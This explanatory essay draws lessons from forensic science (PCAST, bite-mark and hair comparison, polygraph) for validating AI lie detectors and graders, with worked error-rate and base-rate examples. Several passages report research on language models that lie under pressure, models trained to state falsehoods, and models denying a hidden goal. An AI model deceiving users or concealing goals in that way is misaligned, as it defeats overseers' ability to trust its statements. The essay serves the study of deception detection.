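# Lessons from forensic science for validating AI judges of truthfulness

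## What it takes to validate a judge of truthfulness

An AI judge of truthfulness is a system that gives a verdict or a score on whether a speaker is honest or a claim is true. Validating one means testing it on cases with known answers to find out how often it is right and in which direction it errs. Forensic science shows what happens when people skip this step. For decades, American courts heard experts link hairs, bullets and bite marks to defendants, although nobody had properly measured how often those experts were wrong.

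AI judges of truthfulness come in three kinds. The first kind estimates whether a person is lying from a recording of their face, voice or words. The second kind estimates whether a language model is lying. It may be another model that reads the first model's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer), or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The third kind is a language model that developers use to grade other models' claims, marking each answer correct or incorrect against a rubric or an answer key. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that estimating the grader's own errors requires a set of answers that humans have labelled.

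### How doubts about forensic science began

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), starts its history with the early problems of DNA analysis. When prosecutors first brought DNA evidence to court in the late 1980s, people hailed it as infallible. But laboratories had no validated procedure for deciding whether two DNA patterns matched, or for working out how often a match would arise by chance. In *People v. Castro*, a New York murder case of 1989, the independent experts for both sides agreed after a 15-week pretrial hearing that the DNA evidence was unreliable, and the judge excluded it. Scientists from inside and outside forensics then developed procedures that worked.

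Once DNA testing was sound, lawyers could use it to reopen old convictions. By 2016 DNA tests had exonerated 342 defendants, 20 of whom had been sentenced to death, and had identified 147 of the real perpetrators. About half of these wrongful convictions had rested partly on expert testimony that used untested methods or made invalid claims of accuracy.

DNA had established the right answer in some old cases. A hair examiner who wrongly tied a suspect to a crime scene would usually never learn of the mistake, because nobody in an ordinary criminal case has independent knowledge of the right answer. Researchers use the term "ground truth" for the correct answer to each test item, established independently of the method under test.

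Congress responded in November 2005 with a law authorising the National Academy of Sciences to study the field. In its instructions, the Senate noted that there was plenty of analysis of what DNA work required but almost none of what the rest of forensic science needed. A committee led by a federal appeals judge and a biostatistician wrote the resulting report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), for the National Research Council, the academies' research arm. Most of the committee's assignment concerned resources, staffing and good practice. The committee also concluded that nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis could consistently, and with a high degree of certainty, connect a piece of evidence to one specific person or source. It had decided early on that evaluating each discipline in detail was not feasible.

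In 2015, President Obama asked PCAST what else scientists could usefully do. The council concluded that forensic science lacked clear standards for the scientific validity of its methods, and that nobody had evaluated particular methods against such standards. It considered only feature-comparison methods, in which an examiner decides whether a sample from a crime scene and a sample from a suspect came from the same source by judging how similar their features are. After compiling more than 2,000 papers, it evaluated six methods, including bite mark, fingerprint and firearm analysis, and reviewed the Justice Department's supporting material on a seventh, hair comparison.

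*Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* (Physics Today, 2016) quoted Attorney General Loretta Lynch declining PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit. The Justice Department also complained that PCAST had left out numerous studies that seemed to meet PCAST's own criteria. In an addendum answering its critics, PCAST credited the FBI with recognising the need for empirical evidence. That part of the dispute was much more about which studies counted than about whether a method needs them.

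### Honesty and accuracy need different answer keys

Whether a test's answer is correct depends on the question it is used to answer. For example, the National Research Council noted that a study showing examiners can tell which broad group of people a hair came from is not evidence that they can identify the individual. Judging truthfulness similarly involves two questions, whether the speaker believes the statement (honesty) and whether it is true (accuracy). A witness who misremembers a green car as blue and swears that it was blue is making an honest but inaccurate statement.

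*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is a test for language models built around this separation. One of its items concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A speaker could believe either this figure or a wrong one, such as 4%, and then state either one.

| Speaker believes | Speaker says | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 4% | 4% | Yes | No |
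| 11.4% | 4% | No | No |
| 4% | 11.4% | No | Yes |

The bottom two rows are lies, if a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. (Some authors, including Ren and colleagues, also require an intent to deceive.) The last row looks odd because the would-be liar ends up telling the truth. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train detectors for "knowing falsehoods", which they explicitly define so that such a statement can be objectively true.

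A flawless lie detector would therefore clear every sincere mistake, while a flawless fact-checker would pass the accidental truth in the last row and fail the honest error in the second. Ren and colleagues measured honesty and accuracy separately in 27 models. They gave each model a prompt that pressured it to state something false, then asked about the same fact several times without pressure and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. They measured honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Anyone who had tested these models only on factual questions and called the result honesty would have concluded that honesty increased with computing power. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the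 correlations may not describe current ones.

Researchers can in principle get ground truth for accuracy by looking up the facts, or by asking experts when the facts are hard to establish. Honesty is harder to check because it depends on what the speaker believes. In experiments with people, researchers can at least tell some participants to lie and others not to. This method is less reliable with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) found that a prompt meant to make a model lie can instead appear to change what it believes, so the false statement that follows may be honest.

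Training has the same problem. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green, which is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex, with no internal sense of saying something false. Researchers often test lie detectors on such model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of them and found limited evidence that most hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If a detector doesn't flag one of these models, it may have missed a lie or it may be correct.

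The text of an answer cannot show whether the model is being honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same denial is a lie from that model and honest from the other. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Solving these problems would still not eliminate false claims. *Truthful AI* (2021) argued that AI systems could systematically state falsehoods despite being honest, and that a standard of honesty alone would probably be insufficient.

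### Counting the errors

Once every test item has a ground truth, evaluators can compare the judge's verdicts with it. A "positive" is a case where the thing sought is present, such as a lie for a lie detector or a true match for a fingerprint examiner. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of real positives that the method catches. Specificity is the share of real negatives (honest statements, non-matches) that it clears. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it wrongly flags, or one minus the specificity. PCAST gives the example of a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, which means a specificity of 95%.

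Many judges produce a score and flag a statement as a lie when the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest statements. Sensitivity therefore means little on its own, since a judge that flags every statement as a lie has a sensitivity of 100%.

Researchers often combine the two rates into one number. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. For both measures, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, so a judge with a high AUROC can still be used with a bad threshold.

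The treatment of inconclusive verdicts, in which the examiner declines to decide, can change an error rate a great deal. PCAST imagines a method that, in 1,000 tests, gives 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct answers. Its error rate is 1% if the inconclusive results are counted and 100% if they are excluded. PCAST holds that a jury should hear the second figure.

The size of the study also matters. An examiner who makes no false positives in 100 independent tests may still have an actual false positive rate as high as 3%, the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level. If there are no false positives in only 10 tests, the limit is 26%.

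### When lies are rare

Sensitivity and the false positive rate describe how a judge behaves when someone already knows the truth. A person looking at a flagged answer has the opposite problem: given the flag, how likely is a lie? The name for this quantity is positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are really positive. It depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among the cases examined. With sensitivity $s$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

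$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s \times b}{s \times b + f \times (1-b)}$$

The top line is the share of all cases that the judge flags correctly, and the bottom line is the share that it flags, rightly or wrongly.

If 1% of a language model's 10,000 answers are lies, a judge with the two rates from PCAST's illustration would catch 90 of the 100 lies. It would also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 honest answers, or 5%.

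| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 accusations, 90 are correct, or about 15%, even though the judge has exactly its stated error rates. Honest answers outnumber lies by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces many false accusations. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. This judge is right on about 95% of the answers, while a useless one that never flags anything would be right on 99%. Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two judges, at 0.925 against 0.5, but it doesn't account for the base rate, so it can't show that most of the accusations are false.

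If half of the answers were lies, the same judge's accusations would be right 95% of the time. At one lie in ten the figure is 67%, and at one in a thousand it drops below 2%. This matters when reading published results because test sets tend to contain a far higher share of positives than the world does. The National Research Council gives the example of a hypothetical hair study with 100 positives and 100 negatives, where a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% yield a positive predictive value of 98%. With a base rate of 1%, it would be about 32%. Tests of lie detectors can be balanced in the same way. For each question in one of their test sets, Cooney and colleagues pair a prompt that encourages honesty with one that induces a lie. This is sensible for measuring sensitivity and specificity, but the predictive value on such a set does not carry over to ordinary use.

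At a base rate of 1%, the judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its accusations to be correct, and about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct. Both figures assume that sensitivity stays at 90%, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold usually misses more lies. Polygraph screening for spies among government staff has the same base rate problem. The base rate is also often unknown. PCAST raises this about trials, where people may hold very different views of how likely a match was before the test. Nobody has a firm figure for how often deployed language models lie, either, so it seems safer to calculate the predictive value for several plausible base rates than for only one.

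For graders, the labels are often reversed. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a positive is a correct answer, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a real table of this kind for a language model that graded another model's answers to legal questions. Measured against human marks, the grader's sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 97%. The humans agreed with nearly 99% of its passes but only about 72% of its fails, often because an answer it failed was right but underspecified. Whether this is a good grader depends on whether someone plans to act on its passes or its fails.

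### Valid in principle and valid in the case at hand

Good error rates in a study do not make a particular verdict sound, and PCAST treats the two matters separately. It says a method has foundational validity when empirical studies have shown it to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate", at levels that the studies have measured and that suit the intended use. Repeatable means that the same examiner gets the same result again, and reproducible means that different examiners get the same result as each other. For example, before trusting a pregnancy test, people need to know how often it shows a pregnancy where there is none and how often it misses one.

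Validity as applied means that someone carried out the method reliably in the case at hand. If a clinic mixes up two patients' samples, both may get the wrong answer even if the pregnancy test is excellent in principle. Similarly, in forensic DNA analysis, two people's profiles will very rarely match by coincidence, but laboratories sometimes mix up or contaminate samples. PCAST warned that such failures may be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches.

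If each step of a method follows a precise rule, researchers can establish the method's foundational validity by testing the steps one by one. If the method relies on an examiner's judgment, PCAST calls for black-box studies, which give many examiners items with known answers and count the errors without asking how the examiners decided. An AI judge runs automatically, like a rule-bound method, but a large neural network rarely has separate steps that a person could check, so in practice it also needs black-box testing.

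An AI judge can lack either kind of validity. A lie detector with low published error rates has no demonstrated validity as applied if its operator uses it on a new model or changes the threshold without testing it again. The acceptable error rate also depends on the intended use. A false positive rate of 5% may be fine for a tool that picks out answers for a person to reread, where 495 needless rereadings take some hours, but it would be hard to defend in a tool whose flags count as proof of lying.

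PCAST accepted no substitute for measured error rates. Certification, professional societies and codes of ethics do not qualify, since pseudoscientific disciplines have those too. Long experience does not qualify either, because casework seldom reveals the right answer and examiners cannot learn from mistakes they never discover. Similarly, a million verdicts from an AI judge do not show that it is accurate if nobody has checked them against ground truth.

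## Bite marks and the lack of any tested basis

In a bite-mark case, a forensic dentist, or odontologist, compares an injury on someone's skin, usually the victim's, with a suspect's teeth. Forensic dentists also identify human remains from dental records, but that work draws on the whole mouth, whereas a bite usually records only the front teeth.

The American Board of Forensic Odontology (ABFO), which certifies examiners in the United States, publishes guidelines for comparing bite marks with a suspect's teeth. The examiner first decides whether the injury is a human bite by looking for the two arches of the jaws and the marks of individual teeth. If it is, the examiner photographs the mark beside a scale and makes a cast of the suspect's teeth. Traditionally, the examiner then traces the biting edges of the cast onto a transparent sheet and lays it over a life-size photograph of the mark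 to see whether they correspond, though many of these overlays are now made by computer. Under the 2018 guidelines, the examiner may exclude the suspect, decline to exclude the suspect, or call the comparison inconclusive. PCAST noted that there is no well-defined standard for how similar the teeth and the mark must be, so the examiner decides.

To match a bite mark to a person, people's front teeth must differ enough to tell them apart, skin must record the differences faithfully, and examiners must be able to read the record. In *Bitemark Analysis*, a draft review from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2022) considered 403 sources and concluded that the data did not support any of these three premises. Sauerwein and colleagues published the final version in March 2023.

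### Teeth, skin and examiners

The most striking claim that teeth are unique comes from a 1984 paper by Rawson and colleagues, who measured 397 bites in wax. They put the chance of two people's bites matching at less than one in six trillion. To get this figure, they assumed without checking that the position of one tooth is unrelated to the positions of the others, and they never compared the bites with each other. Mary Bush and colleagues later compared 344 dental casts with each other. They found 32 matches on five teeth, although the 1984 model, as PCAST recounts, gave a chance of less than one in a million of finding even one.

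The uniqueness of teeth may matter less than whether skin reliably reproduces any of the differences between them. Iain Pretty, a forensic dentist who has tested bite-mark comparison several times, made this point in a submission to the Texas Forensic Science Commission, which investigates complaints about forensic work and included the submission in its *Final Report on Complaint No. 15.07* (2016). Pretty had no doubt that anything is unique if someone measures it finely enough, but he thought the reliability of skin was the greater question.

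Experiments suggest that skin records the shape of teeth poorly. Bush and colleagues used one set of teeth to make 23 bites in the skin of cadavers, and no two marks measured the same. Lewis and Marroquin pressed dental stamps onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers, who held their arms in one of four positions. Sauerwein and colleagues report that the apparent width of a tooth changed by as much as 54% and the width of the arch by as much as 42%. The distortion also varied within a single mark, so an examiner cannot correct it by resizing the whole photograph. Distortion is probably worse in real bites, because victims struggle and living skin swells, bruises and heals.

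An examiner who expects distortion can also use it to explain away any difference between the mark and the suspect's teeth, in which case the difference no longer counts as evidence against a match.

A few studies have tested examiners on bite marks whose source the researchers knew. In 1975 David Whittaker asked two examiners to match photographs of bites in pigskin to the right dental models. They were wrong for 28% of photographs taken immediately after the bite, 65% of those taken after an hour and 84% of those taken after a day. In a 2001 study by Pretty and David Sweet, ten ABFO-certified examiners had an average false positive rate of 15.9%. The true biter was among the suspects in eight of the ten test cases. This made false positives less likely, because an examiner who picked the closest fit would usually be right. In a 2010 study, some marks came from a biter whose teeth the examiners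 never saw, and certified examiners matched those marks to somebody else 17% of the time.

The certified examiners in the 2001 study did better than guessing, with an average AUROC of about 0.8, where chance is 0.5. But Pretty and Sweet made the bite marks under controlled conditions, by clamping dental casts onto flat areas of skin on dead piglets, and checked that each mark showed enough detail. General dentists with no practical experience of bite marks also scored about 0.8, so training and casework made no visible difference. PCAST concluded that bite-mark analysis is far from meeting the standards for foundational validity.

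### Is the injury a bite mark at all?

In *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*, Freeman and Pretty (2015) tested the step that comes before any comparison with a suspect. They chose 100 cases from about 250 sent in by ABFO-certified examiners, to cover a wide range of body locations and evidence quality. Each case had a photograph showing where the injury was and a close-up with a scale, but no background information.

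Examiners answered online and anonymously. For each case, they said whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion, and then whether the injury was a human bite mark, suggestive of one, or not one. If they called it a bite mark, they also said whether they could identify arches and individual tooth marks. Freeman and Pretty contacted 103 certified examiners, and 39 completed all 100 cases (PCAST gives 38). Participants had been active for about 20 years on average.

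According to PCAST, the examiners were unanimous in only 4 of the 100 cases on whether there was enough evidence, and at least 90% of them agreed in 20. Across all three questions, at least 90% agreed in 8 cases.

Some of this disagreement is less damaging than it looks, because whether the evidence is "enough" depends partly on how cautious the examiner is, and "suggestive" does not contradict either of the other answers. But Pretty told the Texas Forensic Science Commission that, even after setting aside the "suggestive" answers, there were numerous cases in which some examiners said an injury was a bite mark and others said it was not.

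### Agreement and accuracy

Freeman and Pretty had no answer key for the 100 injuries, so they could measure only agreement. But disagreement still limits how accurate the examiners can be. When two examiners give opposite answers about the same injury, at least one is wrong. If they contradict each other on 30 of 100 injuries, they made at least 30 errors in 200 verdicts, and their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. For a larger group, accuracy on each injury cannot exceed the share of examiners who gave the most common answer.

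Even if the examiners had mostly agreed, they could still have been wrong. One examiner had sent in a photograph of a wound from a box cutter accident, and eight participants called it a definite bite mark. If all the participants had, they would have agreed perfectly and all been wrong. People who learn from the same teachers can make the same mistakes, and so could AI judges trained on similar data.

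A Texas jury convicted Steven Mark Chaney in 1987 of murdering John Sweek, despite nine alibi witnesses. Two dentists agreed in their testimony that a mark on Sweek's forearm matched Chaney's teeth. One was sure to "a reasonable degree of dental certainty", and the other, Jim Hales, put the chance that someone else had left the mark at "one to a million". A juror said afterwards that the bite mark had decided the verdict. No credible data supported such odds, and Whittaker had published the pigskin results 12 years before the trial. But Texas courts had admitted bite-mark comparison since a 1954 case about a bite in cheese. In 2015 Hales recanted, and the district attorney's office agreed that the bite-mark evidence was unsupportable. Chaney left prison that October with his conviction set aside, nearly 28 years after the trial.

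### The odontologists' reply

Three professional bodies, including the ABFO and the odontology section of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS), answered the NIST review jointly in 2023. In the AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, they wrote that the field had abandoned assigning a bite mark to one individual many years earlier. They argued that the misidentifications dated from the 1980s and 1990s and that critics were judging today's examiners by the standards of that time. They accepted that DNA had proved some past opinions wrong, that how accurately tooth patterns transfer to skin remains uncertain, and that disagreement between examiners is a major issue.

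The conclusions open to examiners did change, but more recently than the reply suggests. The Texas Forensic Science Commission found that the ABFO's website still listed "The Biter" and "The Probable Biter" as conclusions until early 2016. The newer conclusions also depend on the same untested premises. If skin distorts a mark enough, an examiner may exclude the person who made it. A jury can't tell how much "not excluded" means without knowing how many other people the examiner would also have failed to exclude, and nobody has the population data to estimate that. Pretty found it plausible that examiners could exclude someone whose teeth differ grossly from the mark, but said that the evidence for this does not yet exist.

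The odontologists' better argument is that a feature such as height or eye colour can help to narrow a search without being unique. This is true, but people can measure height reliably and know roughly how common each height is. Researchers would first have to show that bite marks can be measured reliably and find out how common particular dental features are. The odontologists agree in their reply that the field needs better data on the second.

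It also objects that the agreement study was unpublished and had not been peer reviewed, and that poor training or unclear criteria might explain the low agreement. These objections fairly limit what the study shows about how well examiners could do at best, but they are a weaker defence of current practice, because the participants already held the board's certificate and were following its own decision tree. The Texas commission also attributed the delay in publication to political and organisational pressures within the ABFO. In a 2016 British study described by Sauerwein and colleagues, odontologists also disagreed about whether injuries were bite marks, and some changed their own answers when they saw the same injuries eight weeks later.

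DNA from saliva could supply ground truth for bite-mark opinions in real cases. A useful study would count how many of those opinions the DNA confirmed and how many it contradicted. Old casework may be one of the few sources of realistic test items, because ethics boards are reluctant to approve experiments in which people bite each other.

Better equipment does not remove the need for such tests. *Distinguishing actual from 3D-printed bite marks in forensic odontology* (2026) found substantial differences between real marks and copies made with printed teeth, even under standardised laboratory conditions. The experiment did not reproduce the movement or unevenness of real skin.

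A judge of truthfulness relies on a similar chain of assumptions. Lying has to change something observable, such as a speaker's voice or (if such a sign exists) a language model's internal activity, and the judge has to be able to detect the change. A test on known lies and honest statements can check the whole chain, but only if the statements resemble those the judge will assess in use. Although Whittaker's examiners could readily identify bites in wax, that gave courts little evidence about bites in skin. Relying on an AI judge therefore requires evidence that the signal it detects exists in the cases where it will be used.

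## Hair comparison and testimony that went beyond the evidence

DNA testing could show how often bite-mark opinions were wrong in real cases, and in 2002 researchers used it to check microscopic hair comparison the same way. The FBI later found that its examiners had routinely overstated to juries what hair comparison could show.

An examiner compares a questioned hair, usually from a crime scene, with a known sample of around 50 hairs from a suspect or victim. The examiner views two hairs side by side under a comparison microscope and checks more than 20 characteristics, such as the thickness of the shaft, the distribution of pigment and the appearance of the medulla (the core of the hair). The examiner then reports an association, an exclusion or an inconclusive result.

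Hairs from one head differ, so the questioned hair need not match any single known hair in every respect. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023) explain in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* that examiners may instead compare it with the range of features across the whole known sample. This makes an association easier to find, and more people's hair would pass the comparison.

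An association means at most that the person could be the source of the hair. Other people's hair would also have passed the comparison, and nobody knows whether there are ten such people or ten million. In *Forensic Hair Comparisons*, a presentation for the National Academies, Houck recommended telling the court that the hair "could have come from the same source" and that the comparison is not a method of positive identification.

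### Checking the matches against DNA

For a long time, the main evidence that hair comparison was accurate was a 1974 study by Barry Gaudette, which found only nine indistinguishable pairs in 370,230 comparisons. The Department of Justice still cited this result in a supporting document it published in 2016. But PCAST pointed out that Gaudette's single examiner knew that every pair came from two different people, and so had a reason to look for differences. In a similar study in 1990, two examiners made no false matches, but an examiner who hardly ever declares a match will make few false ones. Of 15 pairs that came from the same person, both examiners recognised only two.

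Houck and Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, instead used real casework, reviewing human hairs that the FBI Laboratory received between 1996 and 2000. They compared the examiners' conclusions with the results of mitochondrial DNA testing. People inherit this DNA from their mothers, and laboratories can recover it from a hair without a root. In nine of the 80 associations that examiners had declared (11%), the DNA showed that the hairs came from different people.

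The 11% is the share of declared matches that were wrong, not the false positive rate, which is the share of different-source pairs that examiners wrongly declared to match. Calculating that rate also requires the number of different-source pairs that examiners did not declare to match. The Justice Department argued that the paper contains no such data, and PCAST agreed. However, a hair analyst's presentation for the North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission reproduces a fuller table of Houck and Budowle's results, and its totals agree with the paper's abstract. The results below exclude 34 hairs that had no microscopic comparison.

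| Examiner's verdict | DNA consistent with same source | DNA showed different sources | No clear DNA result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 69 | 9 | 2 | 80 |
| Inconclusive | 15 | 20 | 2 | 37 |
| Exclusion | 0 | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| Total | 84 | 46 | 6 | 136 |

Examiners declared a match for nine of the 46 pairs from different people, a false positive rate of about 20%. If inconclusive verdicts are left out, the rate was nine in 26, or 35%. Both rates are well above 11%.

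The two measures differ because they divide the same nine errors by different totals. Most of the hairs in this casework probably came from the person the police had in mind, so most declared matches were right even though the method was poor at telling people apart. If only one pair in ten had come from the same person, about two thirds of declared matches would have been wrong at the same sensitivity and false positive rate.

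The share of declared matches that are wrong can also be much higher than the false positive rate. In a 1978 study, Gaudette gave each of three trainees a hair to compare with hairs from 100 people, one of whom was the source. The trainees declared six matches in total, and three were wrong. Their false positive rate was only about 1%, because 297 of the 300 comparisons involved hairs from different people.

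The FBI study is small, and its answer key is imperfect because maternal relatives, and some unrelated people, share mitochondrial DNA. A few of the 69 apparently correct matches may therefore also have been wrong. The cases were not a random sample of hair comparisons. Still, the study suggests that examiners had some skill. In *Disentangling Two Issues in the Hair Evidence Debacle* (2015), the law professor David Kaye calculated from it that examiners were 2.9 times as likely to report an association for hairs from the same person as for hairs from different people (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.9). This is weak evidence, which would raise even odds to about three to one, but Kaye argues that it is enough to distinguish hair comparison from astrology.

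### Is a false match an error?

According to the Justice Department's document, if an examiner associates a hair with someone who is not its source, this "does not mean that the microscopic hair association is in error", because the two people's hair may in fact look the same. Houck made a similar point by comparing hair with blood types. A laboratory may correctly find that a bloodstain and a suspect are both type A, even if DNA later shows that the blood came from someone else.

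The blood-type analogy is a reasonable defense of the examiners, who may have described accurately what they saw, but a weaker defense of the method. Scientists know roughly how common type A blood is, so a jury can learn how little a match means, but the Justice Department acknowledged that no study had established how many people share similar hair. PCAST called the department's argument disingenuous because prosecutors present a match to persuade the jury that the hair is the defendant's.

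A committee that covers hair examination told PCAST (2017) that the method's error rate was not currently known but that this did not make the discipline "any less scientific". PCAST replied that the missing rate was the central issue. For someone who has to act on a verdict, it makes little difference whether a false match came from carelessness or from two people having similar hair.

### What examiners told juries

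In 1982 Donald Gates stood trial for murder in Washington, D.C. Michael Malone, an FBI examiner, gave key testimony that Gates's hairs were "microscopically indistinguishable" from hairs on the victim's body. The jury convicted Gates, who was innocent. He was exonerated in 2009.

After exonerations in three cases with flawed testimony by three different FBI examiners, the FBI and the Justice Department agreed in 2012 to review old cases. They worked with the Innocence Project, which seeks to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The reviewers looked at cases from before 2000 in which an examiner had linked a defendant to a crime by hair, the defendant had been convicted and no laboratory had tested the DNA. They counted three kinds of overstatement:

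- The examiner stated or implied that the hair came from one person and nobody else.
- The examiner gave a probability, or described the match as rare in a way that suggested a valid statistic.
- The examiner cited the number of hairs examined in the laboratory, and how seldom two people's hairs had looked alike, as support for the match.

The third kind can sound like a modest report of experience, but examiners seldom learned which of their matches were false. Peter DeForest, a forensic scientist, objected to such testimony as early as 1985. He noted that a laboratory report might state only that two hairs could have a common origin, while the expert went on to tell the court that they had examined thousands of hairs and found no two alike.

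The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), a joint announcement with the other three organisations, reported the first results. Examiners had testified against a defendant in 268 of the trials reviewed, and made erroneous statements in 257 (96%) of them. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of the 35 had been executed. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), the FBI acknowledged that until 2012 its hair examiners had no written standards for explaining their results in court.

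The 96% is the rate of erroneous testimony. It doesn't measure how many of the matches were wrong, though newspapers took it as evidence that the whole field was fake. An examiner could exaggerate a correct match or describe a false one cautiously. Cole and colleagues point out that the 96% is compatible with any false positive rate from 0% to 100%.

The 96% may also be too high as a measure of overstatement. The reviewers flagged a transcript for a single bad statement, even if the testimony as a whole was sound. Kaye compared two statements from Jeffrey MacDonald's case. The reviewers accepted testimony that a hair "microscopically matched" one victim's hair, but rejected testimony that another hair had the same characteristics as a second victim's and was "consistent with" having come from her. The rejected statement seems, if anything, more careful. The FBI has not published the transcripts,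 so outside researchers cannot check how often this happened.

By 2018, the FBI had reviewed 484 transcripts of testimony and found errors in 450 (93%). It also found errors in about half of the 1,729 laboratory reports it had reviewed. Cole and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for the difference is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. The difference could also arise because testimony is longer than a report and gives more opportunities for a bad statement, or because the two sets came from different kinds of cases.

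### What happened to the cases

The Justice Department promised not to raise procedural objections, such as missed deadlines, when defendants in federal cases sought a new trial over the faulty evidence. The FBI offered free DNA testing if a court or prosecutor asked for it. But most of the testimony was in state courts, where each state could decide whether to reopen a case.

Cole and colleagues reported that, as of December 2023, the FBI had never announced that the review was complete or published the names of the cases. They knew of no more than 17 states that had begun audits of their own examiners, and none had published results. Most of the 257 defendants in the first results had not been exonerated, but that doesn't establish whether they were guilty, since some of the evidence may no longer exist or may never have been tested. Across all American laboratories, Cole and colleagues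 counted at least 129 people whose false convictions rested at least partly on hair comparison.

When the FBI's criteria were applied to exoneration cases with state and local examiners, only 39% contained erroneous testimony. In the other 61%, the examiners used wording that the FBI would call appropriate, such as "similar" or "consistent with", and juries still convicted innocent people.

In the Central Park jogger case, the hair examiner Nicholas Petraco testified that hairs on Kevin Richardson's clothing "could have" come from the victim. The prosecutor then told the jury that the hairs "matched". After DNA evidence cast doubt on the convictions, an FBI unit chief said that the hairs had not been suitable for comparison.

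Cole and colleagues conclude that appropriate testimony was just as damaging as erroneous testimony, but their data do not quite establish this, because nobody knows how often state examiners used cautious wording in all their cases. Cautious wording may be common among the exonerations only because it was common overall. The cases do show that cautious wording is not enough to protect a defendant from a weak method.

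Opinions also differ on what examiners should say instead. The Justice Department proposed to bar them from attaching any statistical weight to a match, while PCAST wanted them to state measured figures, such as the share of false associations in the FBI study. Leaving out numbers may not make testimony less persuasive. In an experiment cited by Cole and colleagues, judges and jurors found hair evidence more persuasive when the expert described it in words than in numbers.

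### Overstatement in an AI judge's output

Examiners used hair comparison for decades without measuring its error rate, and they described their results in terms that no available measurement could support. These two failures need separate fixes, because a developer could measure an AI judge's errors carefully and still display its verdicts misleadingly.

Suppose a lie detector labels a statement "94% likely to be a lie". The number may only be a raw score, which ranks statements from less to more suspicious. It is a probability only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 94% of the statements that receive it are lies. Presenting it as a probability without checking this is the second error on the FBI's list. When a language model acting as a judge writes that it is 95% confident, that figure is also just model output, and someone still has to check such figures against ground truth.

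A calibrated score can mislead when the base rate changes. Suppose half of the statements in a test set are lies, and 90% of the statements with a certain score are lies. That score is then nine times as common among lies as among honest statements. If only 1% of statements in ordinary use are lies, only about 8% of those with that score will be lies. Displaying "90%" for that score would then be badly wrong, even if the detector works as it did in the test.

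The other two errors on the list have equivalents too. One is a red label reading "lie detected", which presents an uncertain result as a fact. The other is an advertisement that the system has analysed ten million statements.

Replacing the score with a phrase such as "signs consistent with deception" would avoid giving a false number, but it would leave users in the same position as Richardson's jury. They could not tell how often honest statements get the same label, and they might describe the result to others in stronger terms. Developers could test how users interpret the output by asking them how likely it is that the speaker lied, then comparing their answers with the measured rate of lies among statements given that output.

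## The polygraph and the problem of rare liars

Courts accepted bite-mark and hair comparison with little testing, whereas researchers have studied the polygraph for about a century. In their tests, it tells liars from truthful people better than chance. But US agencies also use it to look for a few spies among thousands of loyal employees, and a test can be much better than chance and still do this badly.

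The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined this use. The Department of Energy had ordered polygraph tests for scientists in sensitive posts after a controversy over alleged espionage at Los Alamos, one of its nuclear weapons laboratories. Congress then had the department ask the council how well such tests work, according to *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by people who worked on the review.

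### What the examiner infers from the chart

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance (which rises with sweating) while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. No bodily response is unique to lying, and people differ so much in how strongly they react that the size of a single response means nothing on its own. The examiner therefore compares the same person's responses to different questions.

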